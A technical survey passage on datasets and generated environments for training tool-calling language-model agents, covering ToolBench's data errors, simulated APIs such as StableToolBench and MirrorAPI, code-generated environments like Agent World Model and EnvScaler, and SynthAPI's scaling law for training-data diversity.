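Researchers don't agree on what to count when they report the size of an API collection. A comparison by Qin and colleagues lists 400 APIs for ToolAlpaca, while *Quality Matters* (Iskander, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) lists 2,300. The corresponding table in *ToolACE* lists 3,938, which is the number of training examples in ToolAlpaca. APIBench is also hard to count. Two of its entries may call the same function, `torch.hub.load`, and differ only in the name of the model to load, so an agent that has learned one has learned most of the other.

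Near-duplicates inflate ToolBench too. In one test, Qin and colleagues gave ToolLLaMA the five endpoints that a search program ranked highest instead of the correct ones. Its average pass rate rose slightly, from 66.7% to 67.3%. They attribute this to RapidAPI having many similar endpoints, among which the search sometimes found better ones. The categories also overlap. When Liu, Hoang and colleagues prepared APIGen, they found both "Finance" and "Financial" among the 49 categories, and they merged the 49 into 21. A category left out of ToolLLaMA's training could therefore have closely resembled one that was included.

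Many of the endpoints only look things up. Tang and colleagues tested their models on 11 real APIs, which provide public holidays, airport details, weather, exchange rates, dictionary definitions, facts about fruit and jokes about Chuck Norris, among other things. None requires the agent to change anyone's data. ToolBench's tree search is also best suited to lookups, because going back to an earlier step doesn't undo the calls already made.

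A large collection can also draw most of its APIs from one catalogue, as TheMCPCompany does from Azure. All of ToolBench's APIs come from RapidAPI, and nearly all of APIGen's come from ToolBench, so adding APIGen to ToolBench provides new requests but almost no new endpoints.

The number of endpoints is also a poor guide to how much practice a model gets with each one. According to *TIER* (2026), ToolACE has about 10,000 examples for 26,000 tools. Even if every example called two tools that appeared nowhere else, about 6,000 tools would never appear in a correct call, and each of the others would appear only once. The GPT-2 experiments by Chang and colleagues suggest that a single example is rarely enough. APIGen's data covers fewer endpoints but has about 16 examples for each.

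A task can require several calls and still be simple. Some of API-BLEND's multi-call examples come from sources that joined separate requests with "and". A parallel example in APIGen might ask for the weather in both Palo Alto and Paris. In these cases no call depends on the response to an earlier one, so the agent can't practise carrying an identifier from one call to the next. The examples in APIBench, API-BLEND and APIGen end with the calls, so a model trained on them doesn't learn to read responses.

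The requests are also easier because a model that writes them while looking at the documentation tends to repeat the documentation's vocabulary. One example request in ToolBench's prompt asks the assistant to "first retrieve available figlet styles" and then generate text art. The matching endpoint is called `list figlet styles`, so the request nearly names the tool and gives the order of the calls. Patil, Zhang and colleagues told GPT-4 not to mention API names, which removes the most obvious hints. But each request is still written for an endpoint that can serve it, while real users have a problem to solve and may ask for something that no available tool can do.

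### Errors in the training examples

Iskander and colleagues examined whether the examples in ToolBench and ToolAlpaca were correct. They asked whether each request was specific, coherent and solvable with the available endpoints, and whether the recorded calls had the right parameters, covered the whole request and included nothing unnecessary. ChatGPT applied these criteria to every training example:

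| Examples with an error in | ToolBench | ToolAlpaca |
|---|---|---|
| The request | 47.3% | 27.2% |
| The calls | 74.4% | 35.5% |
| Parameters specifically | 47.9% | 33.1% |
| Either the request or the calls | 84.0% | 44.8% |

In one example, the user asks for the weather at "a specific location" without naming it, and the recorded call looks up San Francisco. Supervised fine-tuning on this example makes the agent more likely to invent a location when it should ask the user for one. Other errors are less serious. In ToolBench, 45.1% of examples contain at least one unnecessary call, which wastes time but may do no harm.

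The percentages depend on ChatGPT's judgement, which Iskander and colleagues compared with their own on 50 examples from each collection. In the ToolBench sample, 89% of the examples ChatGPT flagged were faulty, and it flagged 95% of the faulty ones. If those rates hold for the whole collection, about 79% of its examples are faulty. The same correction gives about 37% for ToolAlpaca. Samples of 50 are small, but most ToolBench examples almost certainly contain some kind of error.

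Iskander and colleagues then trained models on filtered data. In addition to the six criteria, they scored each example by putting it in the prompt of the model they planned to train and measuring how well that model handled seven test requests. A model trained on 10,000 ToolBench examples that did well on both measures passed 54% of tests, compared with 35% for 10,000 random examples and 45% for the 73,000 examples used for the original ToolLLaMA. On ToolAlpaca, 2,000 filtered examples did about as well as the full 4,200, but 100 test requests were too few to detect a modest difference.

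The researchers measured ToolBench's improvement on a test set they had also cleaned, repairing or discarding requests that were vague, incoherent or unsolvable. Cleaning makes the scores more meaningful, but it also makes the test requests more like the filtered training data. An agent whose users write vague requests might therefore benefit less, especially if filtering removes every vague request from the training data and no one adds examples in which the agent asks for clarification.

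### Use in 2025 and 2026

These collections are old for this field, but researchers still use several of them. *ToolGate* (2026) describes ToolBench as a widely adopted benchmark and data source. *LoopTool* (2025) takes real APIs from earlier collections, including ToolLLM, and adds invented ones. It varies the invented APIs by drawing their topics from one tree of options and their formal constraints, such as naming conventions and parameter types, from a second tree. Researchers also still use the catalogues behind the old collections. For example, *Enhancing Tool Calling in LLMs with the International Tool Calling Dataset* (2026) cites both RapidAPI and public-apis.

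Recent experiments also use data or models from ToolACE and from APIGen, whose data Salesforce released as xLAM. *HyFunc* (2026) compares its method with models from both projects. *Improving Large Language Models Function Calling and Interpretability via Guided-Structured Templates* (2025) trains on ToolACE but notes that only a limited portion is public and that it lacks complex nested calls. Other projects build larger collections from older data. *UniToolCall* (2026), for instance, combines converted public data sets with new synthetic data in a corpus of more than 390,000 examples.

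Newer methods rely less on scraped endpoints. In *ToolACE-DEV* (2025), the model being trained generates its own candidate tools and calls. *ToolWeave* (2026) generates tools from the name of a domain and links them in a graph. It then picks groups of connected tools, plans a task around each group and writes a matching conversation. Choosing connected tools avoids the problem that Qin and colleagues had with random combinations of services.

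Reinforcement learning has also changed what researchers need from a collection. ToolACE and xLAM provide one recorded solution per request and no working tools, so a model can't try another approach and see what happens. *TIER* had to adapt both before using them to train Qwen3-8B. The required parameters in the xLAM data also had to be guessed, because the schemas don't mark them. *TIER* compares the two collections with DepthBench, which was designed for rewards that depend on executing the calls but has only 163 tools and about 1,700 examples.

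## Generated environments that answer the agent's calls

A model can try solutions other than a recorded one only if its environment responds to whatever call it makes. The response can come from the live service, a store of recorded responses, a language model that imitates the service, or generated code that reads and writes a database. Any of these can handle a single lookup, but they behave very differently when one call depends on another.

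### One order through four environments

Suppose a customer of the online shop has one order. The agent calls `create_order` to buy a second water bottle and then `list_orders` to check the result. A correct environment returns a new order number for the first call and a list of two orders for the second.

The live shop does exactly this, but it also ships a bottle, and the next attempt at the same task starts with two orders on file.

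A store of recordings returns whatever the service returned when someone made the same call earlier. If the recording of `list_orders` predates the purchase, the list contains one order and omits the new one. The store has nothing to return for a `create_order` call if nobody recorded one with the same arguments.

A language model that receives only the documentation and the current call will invent a convincing order number, such as #W7310052, in response to one call and a convincing list of orders in response to another. The list will contain #W7310052 only by luck, because that number wasn't in the model's input for the second call. Developers can add the earlier calls or a description of the shop's state to the input, but the model then has to update that state correctly after every call.

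Generated code inserts a row into an `orders` table and then selects the customer's rows. The list has two orders, and it will have two whenever the agent repeats these calls from the same starting point. But the code's author may leave something out. If the code never checks the stock, the agent can order a bottle that the shop doesn't have.

### What happened to ToolBench's live endpoints

ToolBench depended on live services, and its published results soon became hard to reproduce. Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *StableToolBench*, reran ToolLLaMA with tree search on one group of test requests and got a pass rate of 34%, down from the reported 57%. Some of the drop could come from the automatic grader, which was erratic: three runs of ChatGPT on the same requests scored between 46.5% and 55%. But the services had changed too. The researchers had GPT-4 write calls to every ToolBench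 endpoint and sorted the results by keyword:

| Result | Endpoints | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 7,311 | 44.4% |
| Parsing error in the local copy | 4,247 | 25.8% |
| No connection | 2,426 | 14.7% |
| Not authorised | 1,058 | 6.4% |
| Parameter problem | 591 | 3.6% |
| Endpoint not found | 583 | 3.5% |
| Other error | 248 | 1.5% |

Fewer than half the endpoints worked, but the services didn't cause every failure. The parsing errors came from how the benchmark had processed its copy of the documentation, and Guo and colleagues fixed them. Excluding those cases, about 60% of the endpoints worked. The "no connection" group also includes rate limits and timeouts, some of which were probably temporary. Even so, when four in ten endpoints fail, an agent's score depends partly on which RapidAPI services are working that day.

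StableToolBench replaces the live endpoints with a server that tries three sources in turn. It first looks for a recorded response to the same endpoint with the same arguments. If there is none, it calls the real service, and if that fails, GPT-4 writes a response based on the documentation and up to five recorded examples. The server saves the result for next time. When the researchers switched off half of the working tools, ChatGPT's score with tree search fell only slightly, from 68.1% to 67.3%.

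The scores are stable partly because GPT-4, which simulates the APIs, is prompted to leave the error field empty and always provide useful content, so an agent that passes a bad argument may still get a helpful response. Once an invented response is saved, the simulator also returns it whenever the same call is repeated. In a comparison of 70 pairs of real and simulated responses, human judges often couldn't tell which was which. But they looked at one call at a time, so they couldn't have noticed if an order placed in one call was missing from a later one.

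### Training a model on real responses

Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *StableToolBench-MirrorAPI*, tried to make the imitation more faithful by training a model on the behaviour of real services. They collected fresh documentation from RapidAPI and dropped the APIs that didn't respond. For each remaining API, they had a language model invent realistic situations and write 200 calls to suit them, then recorded the real responses.

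They then discarded most of the failed calls, keeping about 10,000 with parameter errors so that the simulator would learn to reject bad input. They also discarded responses that contradicted the documentation, and had GPT-4o invent extra pairs of requests and responses, partly to add data for APIs that had little. This gave them 95,872 pairs for 7,500 APIs, or about 13 each. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model, MirrorAPI, to produce the response from the documentation and the request. Some training examples also included a stronger model's explanation of how the API seemed to work.

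To measure fidelity, Guo and colleagues compared simulated and real responses using BLEU, a score for overlapping word sequences that reaches 100 when two texts are identical:

| Test calls | GPT-4o | MirrorAPI |
|---|---|---|
| APIs with many training examples | 10.0 | 74.2 |
| APIs with few training examples | 14.8 | 86.3 |
| Unseen APIs, successful calls | 13.4 | 35.6 |
| Unseen APIs, failed calls | 10.7 | 89.9 |

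MirrorAPI does well at reproducing the APIs it was trained on. It also does well on failed calls to unseen APIs, probably because many services on RapidAPI share the same error messages. It does less well on successful calls to unseen APIs. BLEU is a strict measure for these calls because it penalizes responses that don't match live data, such as today's temperature, which a simulator can't access and doesn't need to reproduce. But when GPT-4o rated how well the responses fitted the documentation and the request, MirrorAPI scored 6.9 out of 10 on these calls, while o1-preview, a general model without this training, scored 7.7.

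In another test, MirrorAPI scored only 27.1 BLEU on 200 real calls from StableToolBench's store of recordings, and 84.9 after the researchers trained it on the rest of the store. The first 95,000 pairs evidently didn't prepare it well for the calls agents make in that benchmark, because either the APIs were new or the calls were of a different kind.

The results for whole tasks are more encouraging. On 158 requests, agents scored about as well with MirrorAPI as with the live services, but scored much lower when GPT-4o simulated the tools. The researchers had removed requests for which a live tool failed, so the comparison covers only working services.

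This kind of sampling misses rare behaviour. If an API does something unusual on one call in 1,000, then 200 independent calls have an 82% chance of missing it. If filtering leaves 13 pairs, they have an 88% chance of missing something that happens on one call in 100. The calls also aren't independent, because a language model tends to write typical ones.

MirrorAPI would still handle sequences of calls poorly if it had more examples. The freight company's `confirm_slot`, for instance, needs a code from `hold_slot` within 90 seconds. A call written from the documentation alone would contain a made-up code, so the recorded response would be an error. Even with a valid code, a single call and its response couldn't show that the hold expires. The filter also removes cases where a service behaves differently from its documentation, which an agent would benefit from practising on.

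### Simulators that keep track of state

Castellani and colleagues give their simulator a description of the current state along with each call. Their pipeline, SynthTools, divides a field such as financial trading into subdomains and then into tasks, and generates a set of tools for each task, typically 10 to 14. When the agent makes a call, a program checks the parameter names and types. A language model then checks other rules, such as whether an end date comes after the start date, and writes a response consistent with the state. A second model reviewed test calls to every tool, and the researchers removed the unreliable tools, about 14% of the 85,447 generated.

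In an accuracy test, the simulator imitated 20 tools from ACEBench, a benchmark whose tools run as code. It matched the code on 151 of 161 calls (94%). Most mismatches concerned the order of checks, such as whether a tool verifies the user's identity before or after it checks the parameters.

But even with 94% accuracy per response, errors can accumulate over a long episode. *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward* (2026) describes a similar design, in which one language model tracks the state and another writes the tool responses. Human reviewers checked 50 of the tracker's state updates and judged 92% correct. If errors were independent, ten updates in a row would all be correct only 43% of the time. Using a weaker model as the tracker raised the rate of invented tool output from 1.3% to 3.6%.

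Inconsistent responses are a particular problem for reinforcement learning. *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026) points out that a simulated tool may respond differently to the same call in the same state. Two attempts with identical actions can then get different scores, so training rewards one and penalises the other. The paper proposes storing the calls and responses for each task and showing the simulator similar ones before it writes a new response.

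Simulators with state can also be used outside training. In *Gecko* (2026), an agent tries its calls in a simulator and revises them before using the real tools.

The main argument for simulating tools with a language model is that it allows a wider range of tools than generated code does. Castellani and colleagues contend that generated code limits tools to creating, reading, updating and deleting records. One of their examples of a richer tool is a Black–Scholes calculator, which prices financial options. This is an odd example, because a few lines of code can compute the formula exactly, while a language model might make arithmetic errors. The argument is stronger for tools such as a contract reviewer, because no short program could write the response.

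### Agent World Model

In *Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Wang, Xu and colleagues have a language model write the service itself. Their pipeline, Agent World Model, uses GPT-5 and works in five stages:

1. **Scenario.** Starting from 100 popular websites, GPT-5 proposes further sites and apps. A filter keeps those that mainly create, read, update and delete records, so it rejects news sites, for example. After the removal of near-duplicates and a cap on common categories, 1,000 scenarios remain.
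2. **Tasks.** GPT-5 writes ten tasks per scenario. Every task has to be possible through an API, and the user has already logged in.
3. **Database.** The tasks determine the tables. If one task is to cancel an order, the database needs an `orders` table with a status column. GPT-5 also adds sample records so that every task is possible from the start.
4. **Tools.** GPT-5 designs the tool schemas first and then writes the code behind them, about 2,000 lines of Python per environment. An average environment offers 35 tools through MCP.
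5. **Checker.** For each task, GPT-5 writes a function that compares the database before and after the attempt. A language model reads the findings together with the trajectory and gives a reward of 1 for a completed task, 0.1 for a partly completed one and 0 otherwise.

The pipeline runs the database and the code as it generates them. If something fails, it returns the error message to GPT-5 for correction, up to five times. This catches crashes but not mistakes in logic. When two language models reviewed 100 of the environments, one found bugs in 74% of them and the other in 83%. Most were minor, and bugs made only 12% to 14% of tasks impossible. The most common bugs were missing checks on unusual input, so an agent may succeed with calls that a real service would reject.

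The bugs are one reason the checker includes a language model. In one case, the agent asked for a routine that already existed, and the database didn't change. The function alone would have counted this as a failure, but the trajectory showed that the task was done. In another case, the agent created a duplicate event by mistake and added a session to it. All its later calls succeeded, and only the database showed that the intended event was unchanged. Models trained with the combined checker scored at least as well on every benchmark as those trained with either part alone.

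Wang and colleagues trained three sizes of Qwen3 with GRPO on 526 environments, since computing costs ruled out using all 1,000. These are the percentage scores of the 8-billion-parameter model:

| Training | BFCL | τ²-bench | MCP-Universe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.8 | 26.4 | 6.7 |
| Same tasks and tools, simulated by GPT-5 | 52.5 | 31.3 | 6.1 |
| EnvScaler | 36.8 | 39.4 | 5.6 |
| Agent World Model | 65.9 | 33.5 | 11.2 |

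The comparison with GPT-5's simulation is the most informative because it keeps the tasks and tools the same and changes only the source of the responses. Code environments did better than the simulation on all three benchmarks, and this held for the smaller and larger models too. But some of the margins are tiny. The MCP-Universe scores imply 179 test tasks, so the smallest model's advantage there is one task.

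The gain over the untrained model is harder to interpret, because the trained models had practised with the test interface. In both training and testing, agents reached every tool through two general commands, `list_tools` and `call_tool`. A gain from this practice would fit the BFCL results, where the 8-billion-parameter model gained 26.7 points on the simplest tasks and only 1.1 on the hardest. But the model trained on GPT-5's simulation should have had the same practice, and its BFCL score didn't improve.

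The researchers also trained the 4-billion-parameter model on different numbers of environments. With 10, performance fell severely, which they attribute to overfitting. With 100, it improved substantially, and with 526 it improved again, reaching 64.5% on BFCL (54.9% for the untrained model), 22.6% on τ²-bench (15.8%) and 6.7% on MCP-Universe (6.1%).

This is good evidence that a handful of environments is too few, but it doesn't show whether the model had too few environments or too few tasks. Ten environments with ten tasks each provide at most 100 tasks, and each training step uses 64, so the model would see every task again within about two steps. A test with more tasks in the same ten environments would help separate the two explanations.

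### EnvScaler

*EnvScaler* (Song, Chang and colleagues, 2026) also generates code, but it starts from requests in two older collections, ToolACE and API-Bank. A language model infers what kind of service each request implies, plans the service's data, rules and tools, and writes them as a Python class. This produced 191 environments with about 19 tools each.

Before accepting an environment, Song and colleagues test it with 100 calls, some of them deliberately wrong, such as a call to delete a file that doesn't exist. A second model reads the code, the response and the change in state, and judges whether the tool behaved properly. Song and colleagues drop environments that pass fewer than 85% of these checks.

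This tests the tools more thoroughly than simply running the code, but it doesn't show that the tasks are possible. The two models that reviewed Agent World Model's environments judged 47% and 57% of EnvScaler's tasks impossible. Those figures come from Wang and colleagues, who were comparing EnvScaler with their own method, so an independent check would be useful.

The reward also works differently. For each task, a language model writes several functions that check the final state, and the reward is the fraction that return "true". An agent that completes half of a task can therefore get partial credit. But some conditions, such as "the customer's other order is unchanged", may already be true at the start, so an agent could get credit for them by doing nothing.

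EnvScaler's lead on τ²-bench may come from practice in conversation, because part of its training includes a simulated user and Agent World Model's training doesn't. Wang and colleagues suggest another explanation, that the requests EnvScaler started from may overlap with the benchmark.

### What the environments vary and what they hold fixed

Each method widens some dimensions of the API space and leaves others alone:

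| Method | Widens | Holds fixed |
|---|---|---|
| StableToolBench | The arguments an agent can try on 16,464 real endpoints | Stored state, and mostly successful responses from the simulator |
| MirrorAPI | Arguments and realistic response formats for 7,500 real APIs | Stored state, call order and the date of recording |
| SynthTools | Endpoints and subject areas, including tools that do more than manage records | Small toolsets and clean schemas that list each tool's errors |
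| Agent World Model | Endpoints and call sequences across 1,000 services | Record management, a logged-in user and one set of sample data per service |
| EnvScaler | Starting states, with about 37 scenarios per service, and conversations with users | Themes from two older collections and one program structure |

Like the apps of Szot and colleagues, Agent World Model's services all come from a single model, which uses the same instructions and Python libraries each time. Wang and colleagues found no duplicated functions between environments and almost no shared endpoint names. They also tried two other models as generators and got about the same diversity, measured by how far apart the environments' descriptions and schemas were. But these measures may not detect shared conventions, such as the same date format or way of paging through long lists.

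The schemas are also unusually accurate, apart from bugs, because GPT-5 writes the code to match them. The schema for a generated freight company would therefore probably state the unit of weight, though the company's holds would probably never expire.

A simulated environment named after a real product may not behave like it. Agent World Model includes environments called Gmail, Jira and Salesforce, but GPT-5 designed them without using the real APIs. Developers could check such imitations with the method in *MCP-Persona* (2026), which reconstructs the state before a real call, runs the simulated tool from that state and compares the two responses. By two measures of text similarity, the responses from its simulated tools were about three times as close to the real ones as a baseline's were. The baseline returned generic error messages instead of the real servers' error codes and formats,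 which an agent needs to understand to correct a failed call.

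## Which kinds of diversity improve performance on unseen tools

Developers can add training tasks by using new services, making new requests to existing services, or repeating old requests over new databases. Each choice expands coverage of a different part of the API space. Three studies from 2026 varied these choices and tested the trained models on unseen tools. In the largest, Szot and colleagues at Apple trained 849 models on different mixtures from one generator, SynthAPI.

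### Four settings in one generator

SynthAPI builds its apps before its tasks. For each of the 64 apps, Gemini 3.1 Pro lists what a user can do there, such as starting a return or applying a promo code. It then writes the data types the app needs and the Python functions that work on them. The apps fall into eight categories: shopping, music, productivity, finance, fitness, messaging, utilities and social. Of the 10,472 APIs, 6,266 change data and the rest only read it, so the agent gets practice with side effects that read-only APIs would not provide.

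For each task, the generator picks a few of the app's functions and writes a short instruction, a checker, a starting database and a reference solution. It keeps the task only if the checker rejects the starting database and accepts the database the reference solution produces.

Four settings control the mixture:

- **A** is the number of apps.
- **T** is the number of instructions per app.
- **S** is the number of starting databases per instruction.
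- **D** is the amount of data in each database. At D = 1 the database holds roughly what the task requires, and each further unit adds a batch of plausible but irrelevant records.

Suppose one instruction in a shopping app is to buy a red mug. A higher T adds other instructions, and a higher S repeats the mug purchase in shops with different stock and customers. A higher D fills the customer's account with old orders and the shop with similar mugs. The number of training tasks is N = A × T × S, which doesn't depend on D.

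Szot and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning because reinforcement learning in hundreds of settings would have cost too much. A teacher model, GLM-5.2, made up to four attempts at each task, and they kept the first successful one. They then trained Qwen3.5 models with 2, 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters on subsets of the 458,752 resulting trajectories.

To compare the mixtures, they tested every model on AppWorld and on 100 tasks in four new SynthAPI apps. They rescaled each benchmark's scores so that 0 is the model's score before training and 1 is the best score any trained model reached, then averaged them.

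### The best mixture depends on the budget

With one database per instruction and D = 2, eight apps gave the 9-billion-parameter model its best results at budgets of 64 to 512 tasks. At 4,096 tasks or more, 64 apps were clearly best. The other model sizes followed the same pattern.

A likely reason is that with 512 tasks spread over 64 apps, training includes only eight tasks per app, too few for the model to learn how an app's calls work together when the median app has 144 endpoints. This agrees with Chang and colleagues' GPT-2 experiments, in which a model needed repeated evidence before it generalised reliably. With 4,096 tasks, each of the 64 apps gets 64 tasks, and adding more tasks in the same few apps helps less than adding new apps.

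The experiment's design partly determines the lower end of this comparison, though. The smallest number of tasks per app (T) was 8, so a set of 64 tasks had to use eight apps, and a set with 64 apps had at least 512 tasks.

The best number of databases per instruction also grew with the budget. One was best up to about 512 tasks, two from there to 4,096, and four beyond that. Extra irrelevant data helped most at high budgets, where D = 4 did much better than D = 1 or D = 2.

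Szot and colleagues repeated the app comparison on SimSAT, a collection in which a language model simulates the tool responses. With 128 to 512 tasks, training on 32 apps generally gave worse results than training on 8 or 16, but with 1,024 tasks it gave better results than training on 16. The two projects share several authors, but their environments work differently, so the reversal probably isn't caused by something specific to SynthAPI's code.

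### A formula for the mixture

Szot and colleagues summarise these results in a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's normalised score P from the four settings:

P = σ(c₀ + c_A log₂(A·S·D)) · σ(b₀ + b_T log₂ T)^ν

σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) rises from 0 to 1 as x grows. The factor containing A, S and D sets an upper limit, and the factor containing T gives the fraction of that limit the model reaches. The other five symbols are constants, fitted separately for each model size. For the 9-billion-parameter model, they are c₀ = −0.25, c_A = 0.236, b₀ = −0.41, b_T = 0.495 and ν = 1.46.

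The law reproduces the crossover in the number of apps. At 512 tasks, with S = 1 and D = 2, it gives 0.60 for eight apps and 0.52 for 64. At 4,096 tasks, it gives 0.65 for eight apps and 0.72 for 64.

The researchers also compared two ways of spending a budget of 32,768 tasks. A task-heavy recipe has 32 apps, 1,024 instructions per app, one database per instruction and D = 2. A diverse recipe has 64 apps, 128 instructions per app, four databases per instruction and D = 4.

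For the task-heavy recipe, A·S·D = 32 × 1 × 2 = 64, and log₂ 64 = 6, so the ceiling is σ(−0.25 + 0.236 × 6) = σ(1.166), or about 0.76. Since log₂ 1,024 = 10, the model reaches σ(−0.41 + 0.495 × 10)^1.46, or 98%, of that ceiling. The predicted score is 0.75.

The diverse recipe has A·S·D = 64 × 4 × 4 = 1,024, which raises the ceiling to σ(2.11), or 0.89. With log₂ 128 = 7, the model reaches 93.5% of that ceiling and scores 0.83. Having fewer instructions per app lowers the share of the ceiling reached by about five percentage points, but the higher ceiling more than offsets this.

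The same calculation with the constants for the other sizes gives:

| Model size | Task-heavy recipe | Diverse recipe | Difference | Average error on held-out runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.09 | 0.004 |
| 4B | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.05 | 0.051 |
| 9B | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.08 | 0.026 |
| 27B | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.03 | 0.028 |

To test extrapolation, Szot and colleagues fitted the law without the quarter of runs that used the most compute, then predicted the results of those runs, some of which used 16 times as much compute as any run in the fit. The average error was 0.0285. A formula with only the number of tasks had an average error of 0.1706, about six times as large. This formula gives both recipes the same score because both have 32,768 tasks.

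This is strong evidence that the mixture matters in SynthAPI, but weaker grounds for recommending one over another, because at 4B and 27B the predicted difference between the recipes is about as large as the law's average error.

### The recipes on four benchmarks

Szot and colleagues then trained models on both recipes and on the full collection, which has 14 times as many tasks and which they repeated four times. For comparison, they also trained on Nemotron-Agentic, an NVIDIA collection of about 335,000 trajectories with simulated tools. Besides AppWorld and the new SynthAPI apps, they tested the models on the multi-turn part of the Berkeley leaderboard (BFCL) and on ASTRA-Bench, which covers personal-assistant tasks in six apps. The table gives the percentage of tasks each model completed, with the harder of AppWorld's two test sets:

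| Benchmark | Size | Untrained | Nemotron | Task-heavy | Diverse | Full collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld | 4B | 14.7 | 17.5 | 38.4 | 45.0 | 66.4 |
| | 9B | 26.4 | 20.8 | 53.0 | 56.2 | 77.0 |
| | 27B | 61.5 | – | 73.8 | 74.1 | 81.5 |
| ASTRA-Bench | 4B | 57.4 | 54.4 | 71.1 | 72.3 | 74.2 |
| | 9B | 71.8 | 67.7 | 74.2 | 75.5 | 76.8 |
| | 27B | 80.2 | – | 77.3 | 79.3 | 82.3 |
| BFCL, multi-turn | 4B | 27.3 | 15.9 | 44.9 | 48.8 | 51.1 |
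| | 9B | 39.3 | 39.7 | 47.5 | 49.9 | 53.6 |
| | 27B | 54.4 | – | 59.6 | 61.5 | 65.0 |
| New SynthAPI apps | 4B | 0.3 | 1.0 | 51.3 | 56.0 | 53.0 |
| | 9B | 1.5 | 0.5 | 56.0 | 63.0 | 64.0 |
| | 27B | 20.0 | – | 64.0 | 68.0 | 69.8 |

The diverse recipe beat the task-heavy one in all 12 comparisons, which would be unlikely if the mixture made no difference. But outside SynthAPI's own apps, its lead was modest, between 0.3 and 6.6 points. Averaged over the other three benchmarks, the lead shrank from 3.9 points for the 4B model to 1.4 for the 27B model, although it grew slightly on ASTRA-Bench. On AppWorld, the lead for the 27B model was 0.3 points, or about one of the 417 tasks.

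Neither recipe reliably improved the strongest model, the 27B. Training on either one lowered its score on ASTRA-Bench and on AppWorld's easier test set, where it fell from 81.8% to 78.6% with the task-heavy recipe and to 81.0% with the diverse one. Only the full collection improved it on every benchmark. The quantity of data also made a large difference. On AppWorld, the 4B and 9B models gained 3 to 7 points when the diverse recipe replaced the task-heavy one, and about 21 more when the full collection replaced the diverse recipe.

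The older collections did much worse. Training on Nemotron-Agentic lowered the score in five of eight cases. The AppWorld scores for ToolACE and ToolAlpaca, which Szot and colleagues take from the SimSAT paper, are mostly below those of the untrained models:

| Model and test set | Untrained | ToolACE | ToolAlpaca | SimSAT | SynthAPI, diverse recipe | SynthAPI, full collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
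| 4B, easier set | 47.5 | 20.2 | 25.7 | 66.8 | 47.0 | 81.0 |
| 4B, harder set | 14.7 | 10.9 | 17.3 | 58.8 | 45.0 | 66.4 |
| 9B, easier set | 45.4 | 18.6 | 24.4 | 74.5 | 58.2 | 83.3 |
| 9B, harder set | 26.4 | 12.4 | 15.7 | 65.4 | 56.2 | 77.0 |

ToolACE has more than twice as many endpoints as SynthAPI, so a large number of tools isn't enough. ToolACE's examples contain no working tools and few long tasks, while AppWorld requires many dependent calls. Simulated responses can't be the whole explanation, because SimSAT uses them too and beats SynthAPI's diverse recipe in every row. SimSAT simulates long tasks, so the length and complexity of its episodes may matter more than the source of the responses.

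Szot and colleagues also used BFCL to compare their full collection with published results for other executable environments, this time training the older Qwen3 models. At 8B, SynthAPI scored 55.6%, compared with 51.9% for EnvScaler, 49.0% for EnvFactory, 42.3% for Agent World Model and 41.3% for the untrained model. The researchers caution that these results don't show which method of generating environments is best, because the other three projects used much smaller data sets and added reinforcement learning.

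### What the law assumes

The formula contains only the product A·S·D, so doubling the number of apps has the same effect on the ceiling as doubling the databases per instruction or the irrelevant data. For example, eight apps with S = 4 and D = 4 have the same ceiling as 64 apps with S = 1 and D = 2, since both products are 128. This equivalence is surprising for unseen tools, and it follows from the choice of formula. Comparing the two mixtures at the same T would test it.

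Some of the study's results suggest that the three settings aren't interchangeable. The researchers report a large improvement at D = 4 over both D = 1 and D = 2, but the formula gives each doubling the same weight. The comparison of recipes doesn't separate the effects of the settings, because it changes all four at once. By the formula for the 9B model, raising D, which requires no new tools, accounts for between a quarter and a half of the diverse recipe's advantage, depending on the order in which the changes are made.

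The score also favours SynthAPI. The four held-out apps make up half of it, or a third if AppWorld's two test sets count separately. Gemini wrote these apps from the same prompts as the training apps, so an agent that has learned patterns in Gemini's output has an advantage on them. The untrained 4B model completed 0.3% of the tasks in these apps and the trained versions completed more than 50%, a far larger gain than on ASTRA-Bench.

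AppWorld is an independent benchmark, but its simulated Amazon, Spotify and Gmail resemble the shopping, music and messaging apps in the training set. Agents also use the same interface in training and in every test, writing Python code and looking up tools with the same few commands. The action format is modelled on AppWorld's. As with Agent World Model, practice with the interface may account for part of the gain over untrained models. Both recipes provide this practice, so it can't explain the difference between them.

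The extrapolation test covers larger runs on the same 64 apps, so it doesn't show what would happen with 640 apps, another generator or a ninth category. The compute measure also counts only the 721 million tokens that the student learns to write, out of 5.9 billion in the data. Irrelevant records lengthen the tool responses, so a higher D may take more compute than the law's budget comparison suggests.

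### More domains with the same number of tasks

SynthAPI trained models to imitate a teacher, so its results don't show whether diversity also helps a model that learns from its own attempts. Tu, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested this with reinforcement learning in *ScaleEnv*. They had language models write code for 16 services, including job seeking, pet care and stock trading, with about 50 tools each. The generator starts each task from a working chain of tool calls, then adds related tools and data so that an agent exploring another route doesn't run into missing records.

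Tu and colleagues trained Qwen3 models on 2, 4, 8 and 16 of these domains, always with 1,024 tasks in total, so the number of tasks per domain fell from 512 to 64. They tested the models on τ²-bench and VitaBench, which covers deliveries, in-store services and travel booking. The share of tasks that a model solved at least once in four attempts rose at every step on both benchmarks and hadn't fully levelled off at 16 domains.

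On VitaBench, training on the first four domains added about 4 points, and the next twelve added between 1 and 2. The untrained 8-billion-parameter model completed 9.8% of tasks on average. Training on one set of four domains raised this to 13.8%, and training on a different set of four raised it to 13.3%. The main model, trained on 16 domains, reached 15.0%, but it may also have had more tasks, since the researchers generated 2,560 in all.

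Tu and colleagues included the two four-domain sets to check that the gains didn't depend on a lucky choice of domains. The similar scores are reassuring, but both sets include job seeking, even though the paper describes them as non-overlapping. Tu and colleagues also conclude that diversity matters more than the number of tasks, which the experiment can't show because it never varied that number.

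Another of their experiments shows that the gain from training depends heavily on the quality of the environments. The 8B model averaged 30.1% on τ²-bench before training and 38.5% after it. When the researchers skipped the step that runs each task's calls and repairs its database, the trained model averaged only 32.5%, a loss of about 70% of the gain. A task that asks the agent to refund an order that doesn't exist teaches it little, even if the task's domain is unusual.

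### Real tools and questions

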